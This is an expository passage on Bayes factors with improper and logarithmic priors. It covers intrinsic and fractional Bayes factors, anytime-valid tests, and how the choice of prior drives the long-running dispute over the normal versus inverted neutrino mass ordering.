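Jeffreys chose the Cauchy shape for the prior on δ to meet two requirements. The first is that a single reading should leave the odds unchanged, because an offset and a large random error explain it equally well. Any symmetric proper prior for δ meets this requirement. The second is that two identical nonzero readings should make an offset certain, because they show no scatter. A normal prior for δ with standard deviation 1 gives a Bayes factor of only 1.7 in this case, because it gives very little probability to offsets many times larger than s. The Cauchy density falls slowly enough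 to make the Bayes factor infinite.

### Using data to fix the constant

The exception does not apply to the seller's claim, because only one hypothesis there leaves s unknown. Statisticians have proposed using some of the data to set c in such cases.

James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed the intrinsic Bayes factor in 1996. They set aside just enough data to make the posterior proper, and use that posterior as the prior for the rest. For the seller's claim, one reading is enough. The constant cancels, but the result depends on the reading:

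| Reading set aside (mg) | Bayes factor against the seller's claim |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 18 |
| 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 |

The misses of 2.5 and 3 mg are the best evidence against the claim, so setting one of them aside discards much of that evidence. Berger and Pericchi therefore average over all the possible choices. But the arithmetic mean of the five results is 11.5 and the geometric mean is 7.7, so the analyst still has to choose which mean to use.

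Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor, from 1995, requires choosing a small power b instead of a reading. It raises the whole likelihood to the power b and uses that fraction of the evidence to make the prior proper. With b = 1/5, the equivalent of one reading in five, the Bayes factor against the seller is 10.0. With b = 2/5, it is 6.8.

Strachan and van Dijk repeat a more basic objection from Carmen Fernández, Eduardo Ley and Mark Steel, that using data to set the constant involves invalid conditioning, so the result can't be interpreted as a probability given the data. The objection applies to the averages and the fractional version, but not to a single reading set aside in advance, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. Strachan and van Dijk prefer proper priors whose limits widen at controlled rates. By treating the overall size of the parameters as common to all the models, they also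 find a few improper priors that give definite Bayes factors without a repair. But they warn against using these directly, because a prior's total mass then no longer plays its normal part in the comparison.

### Tests that can stop at any time

When both hypotheses contain the unknown scale, the 1/s prior has an advantage that does not depend on accepting Bayesian statistics. Suppose the technicians check for an offset after every reading and stop as soon as the evidence looks convincing. With an ordinary p-value, they would eventually find an offset even in a perfect balance. Jeffreys's Bayes factor limits this risk. Because both hypotheses use 1/s, it depends only on the ratios between the readings, and if there is no offset, these ratios have the same distribution for every s. The probability that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 when there is no offset is therefore at most 1/20, however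 many readings the technicians take.

Muriel Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022), extend this to other groups of transformations, with the right Haar prior in place of 1/s. They prove that, in the worst case, no other test statistic with this kind of guarantee accumulates evidence faster on average. The proof requires the group to be amenable, the condition that Flatland violates. When there are several right Haar priors, as in McCullagh's Cauchy example, estimates can depend on which one is used, but the results of these tests do not.

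In 1976, Tze Leung Lai published a method that combines the 1/s prior with a flat prior for μ to produce intervals for μ. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the intervals at all sample sizes contain the true value. Hongjian Wang and Aaditya Ramdas studied this method in 2023. The flat prior gives the statistic behind the intervals an infinite average, so the usual proof fails and Wang and Ramdas needed a stronger inequality. They also replaced the flat prior with a normal one, which restores the usual guarantee.

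### The ordering of the neutrino masses

A Bayes factor can depend heavily on a logarithmic prior even when the constant cancels, and physicists have argued about one such case since 2017. Neutrinos are very light particles with three different masses, m₁, m₂ and m₃. They change type as they travel, and experiments on these oscillations measure the differences between the squares of the masses. The square of m₂ exceeds that of m₁ by about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ eV² (physicists measure such masses in electronvolts, eV). The square of m₃ differs from both by about 2.5 × 10⁻³ eV², but in 2017 nobody knew in which direction. In the normal ordering m₃ is the heaviest mass, and in the inverted ordering it is the lightest. If the lightest mass is close to zero, the two possibilities are:

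| Ordering | Lightest (eV) | Middle (eV) | Heaviest (eV) | Sum (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0 | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| inverted | 0 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.099 |

Cosmological observations limit the sum of the neutrino masses, because heavier neutrinos would have smoothed out the distribution of galaxies. By 2017 the upper limit was 0.13 eV, which both orderings can satisfy.

Simpson, Jimenez and colleagues (2017), in *Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy*, nevertheless obtained odds of 42 to 1 for the normal ordering. They used logarithmic priors for all three neutrino masses, arguing that each mass was uncertain by many orders of magnitude before any measurements and that a flat prior would artificially favour the highest of these.

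The simplest version of Simpson and colleagues' argument gives each neutrino mass m the prior 1/m. The prior is the same for both orderings, so its constant cancels. But the experiments fix squared masses, and since d(ln m) = d(m²)/(2m²), a narrow range of m² has a prior weight proportional to 1/m². The lightest and heaviest masses are nearly the same in both orderings, so the odds depend on the middle one. It is about 0.0087 eV in the normal ordering and 0.05 eV in the inverted one, which gives odds of about (0.05/0.0087)², or 33 to 1, in favour of the normal ordering. Simpson and colleagues put these odds at about 32 to 1 before using any cosmological data.

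Their main analysis was more flexible. It drew the logarithms of the three masses from a normal distribution with an unknown centre and width, with log-uniform priors on both. Without cosmological data, the odds were only 2.6 to 1, because a narrow distribution can produce three nearly equal masses, for which the two orderings are about equally plausible. The cosmological limit on the sum of the masses excluded most such cases and raised the odds to 42 to 1.

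Within weeks, Schwetz, Freese and colleagues (2017) replied in *Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"* that the odds came almost entirely from the prior. Logarithmic priors favour masses of very different sizes, while the inverted ordering needs two that are nearly equal. Other analyses had used priors that gave roughly even odds before the cosmological data were included, and the data then raised the odds only to between 2 and 3 to 1.

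Gariazzo, Archidiacono and colleagues (2018), in *Neutrino masses and their ordering*, tested this by describing the same masses in two ways. With logarithmic priors on all three masses, they also found strong evidence for the normal ordering. When they used the lightest mass and the two differences between squared masses instead, the odds fell to about 12 to 1, which came from how well each ordering fitted the oscillation data. Switching between a flat and a logarithmic prior for the lightest mass made almost no difference. The lightest mass is an unknown scale that both orderings share, much like s in Jeffreys's test, whereas the middle mass differs between them.

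The two sides disagree more about when the orderings were equally probable than about the calculation. Simpson and colleagues assume even odds before anyone had measured the mass differences, so finding that one difference is 33 times the other counts as evidence for the normal ordering. Their critics assume even odds after that discovery. Simpson and colleagues' position is consistent, but their evidence is only as good as the assumption that all three masses come from one broad distribution on a logarithmic scale, which can hardly be tested with three masses.

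The dispute resumed in 2022, when the original group's *Neutrino Masses and Mass Hierarchy* reported odds between 140 and over 2,000 to 1, depending on the prior. In *Neutrino mass and mass ordering*, Gariazzo, Gerbino and colleagues (2022) compared five priors and found that the Bayes factor varied by up to a factor of 33 for the same data. They also tested the logarithmic prior without any data. They drew sets of three masses at random and counted a set as normal if the heaviest mass stood apart from the other two. A very narrow distribution produced the two orderings equally often, but the widest one they tried favoured the normal ordering by 16 to 1. They concluded that the evidence was moderate, at 2.7 standard deviations, and came mostly from oscillations.

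### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

New data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of galaxies, have since lowered the limit on the sum of the masses to 0.064 eV, well below the inverted ordering's minimum of 0.099 eV. *From Evidence to Evident* (Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes the 2017 authors, reports a Bayes factor of over 460 for the normal ordering even with a reference prior, which works out as flat in the sum. With logarithmic priors, the factor is about 11,000. The paper concludes that the data now outweigh the prior.

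That conclusion depends on a limit that they take at face value. The curve they fit to the cosmological data peaks at a mass sum of −0.036 eV, which is impossible, and even the smallest sum allowed by the normal ordering is 2.2 standard deviations above the peak. This could mean there is a problem with the data or the cosmological model. Using the same curve and the reference prior, cosmology contributes a factor of about 16, and most of the rest comes from oscillation data. If dark energy changes over time, as some of the DESI data suggest, the factor from cosmology falls to about 3. Jimenez and colleagues still report a total above 40 in that case, but *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) finds that cosmological data then cannot be used to distinguish the orderings.

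Jimenez and colleagues also use a Bayes factor to compare the priors themselves, and the result again depends on the cut-offs. With the same neutrino data, the Bayes factor favours the logarithmic prior over the reference prior by 4,700 to 1 if no mass can exceed 0.5 eV, and by about 140,000 to 1 if the maximum is 1 eV. Nearly all of this change arises because the integral of the reference prior grows as the fifth power of the maximum, so doubling the maximum dilutes that prior by a factor of 32.

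Evidence from the oscillation experiments depends much less on such choices. *Lessons from the first JUNO results* (Esteban et al., 2026) combined the world's oscillation data with early results from JUNO, a neutrino detector in southern China. The best fit with the normal ordering was about 10 times as probable as the best fit with the inverted ordering, or about 110 times when data on atmospheric neutrinos were included. In September, *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO* (JUNO Collaboration, 2026) combined 207 days of JUNO data with accelerator measurements and obtained a preference for the normal ordering of at least 2.1σ, with a Bayes factor of 10.18. A check in November, *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?* (2026), obtained 2.1σ to 2.2σ.

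The preference arises because different experiments measure the larger mass difference in different ways, and their results agree better if the ordering is normal. *Evidence for Normal Neutrino Ordering with Combined Atmospheric Neutrino Experiments* (2026) applies the same comparison to JUNO and three atmospheric detectors. A significance of about 2σ is far below the 5σ particle physicists usually require for a discovery, and a Bayes factor of 10 is smaller than the 42 of 2017. But both orderings share the larger mass difference as an unknown, so its prior largely cancels, and the comparison needs no prior for the three separate masses.
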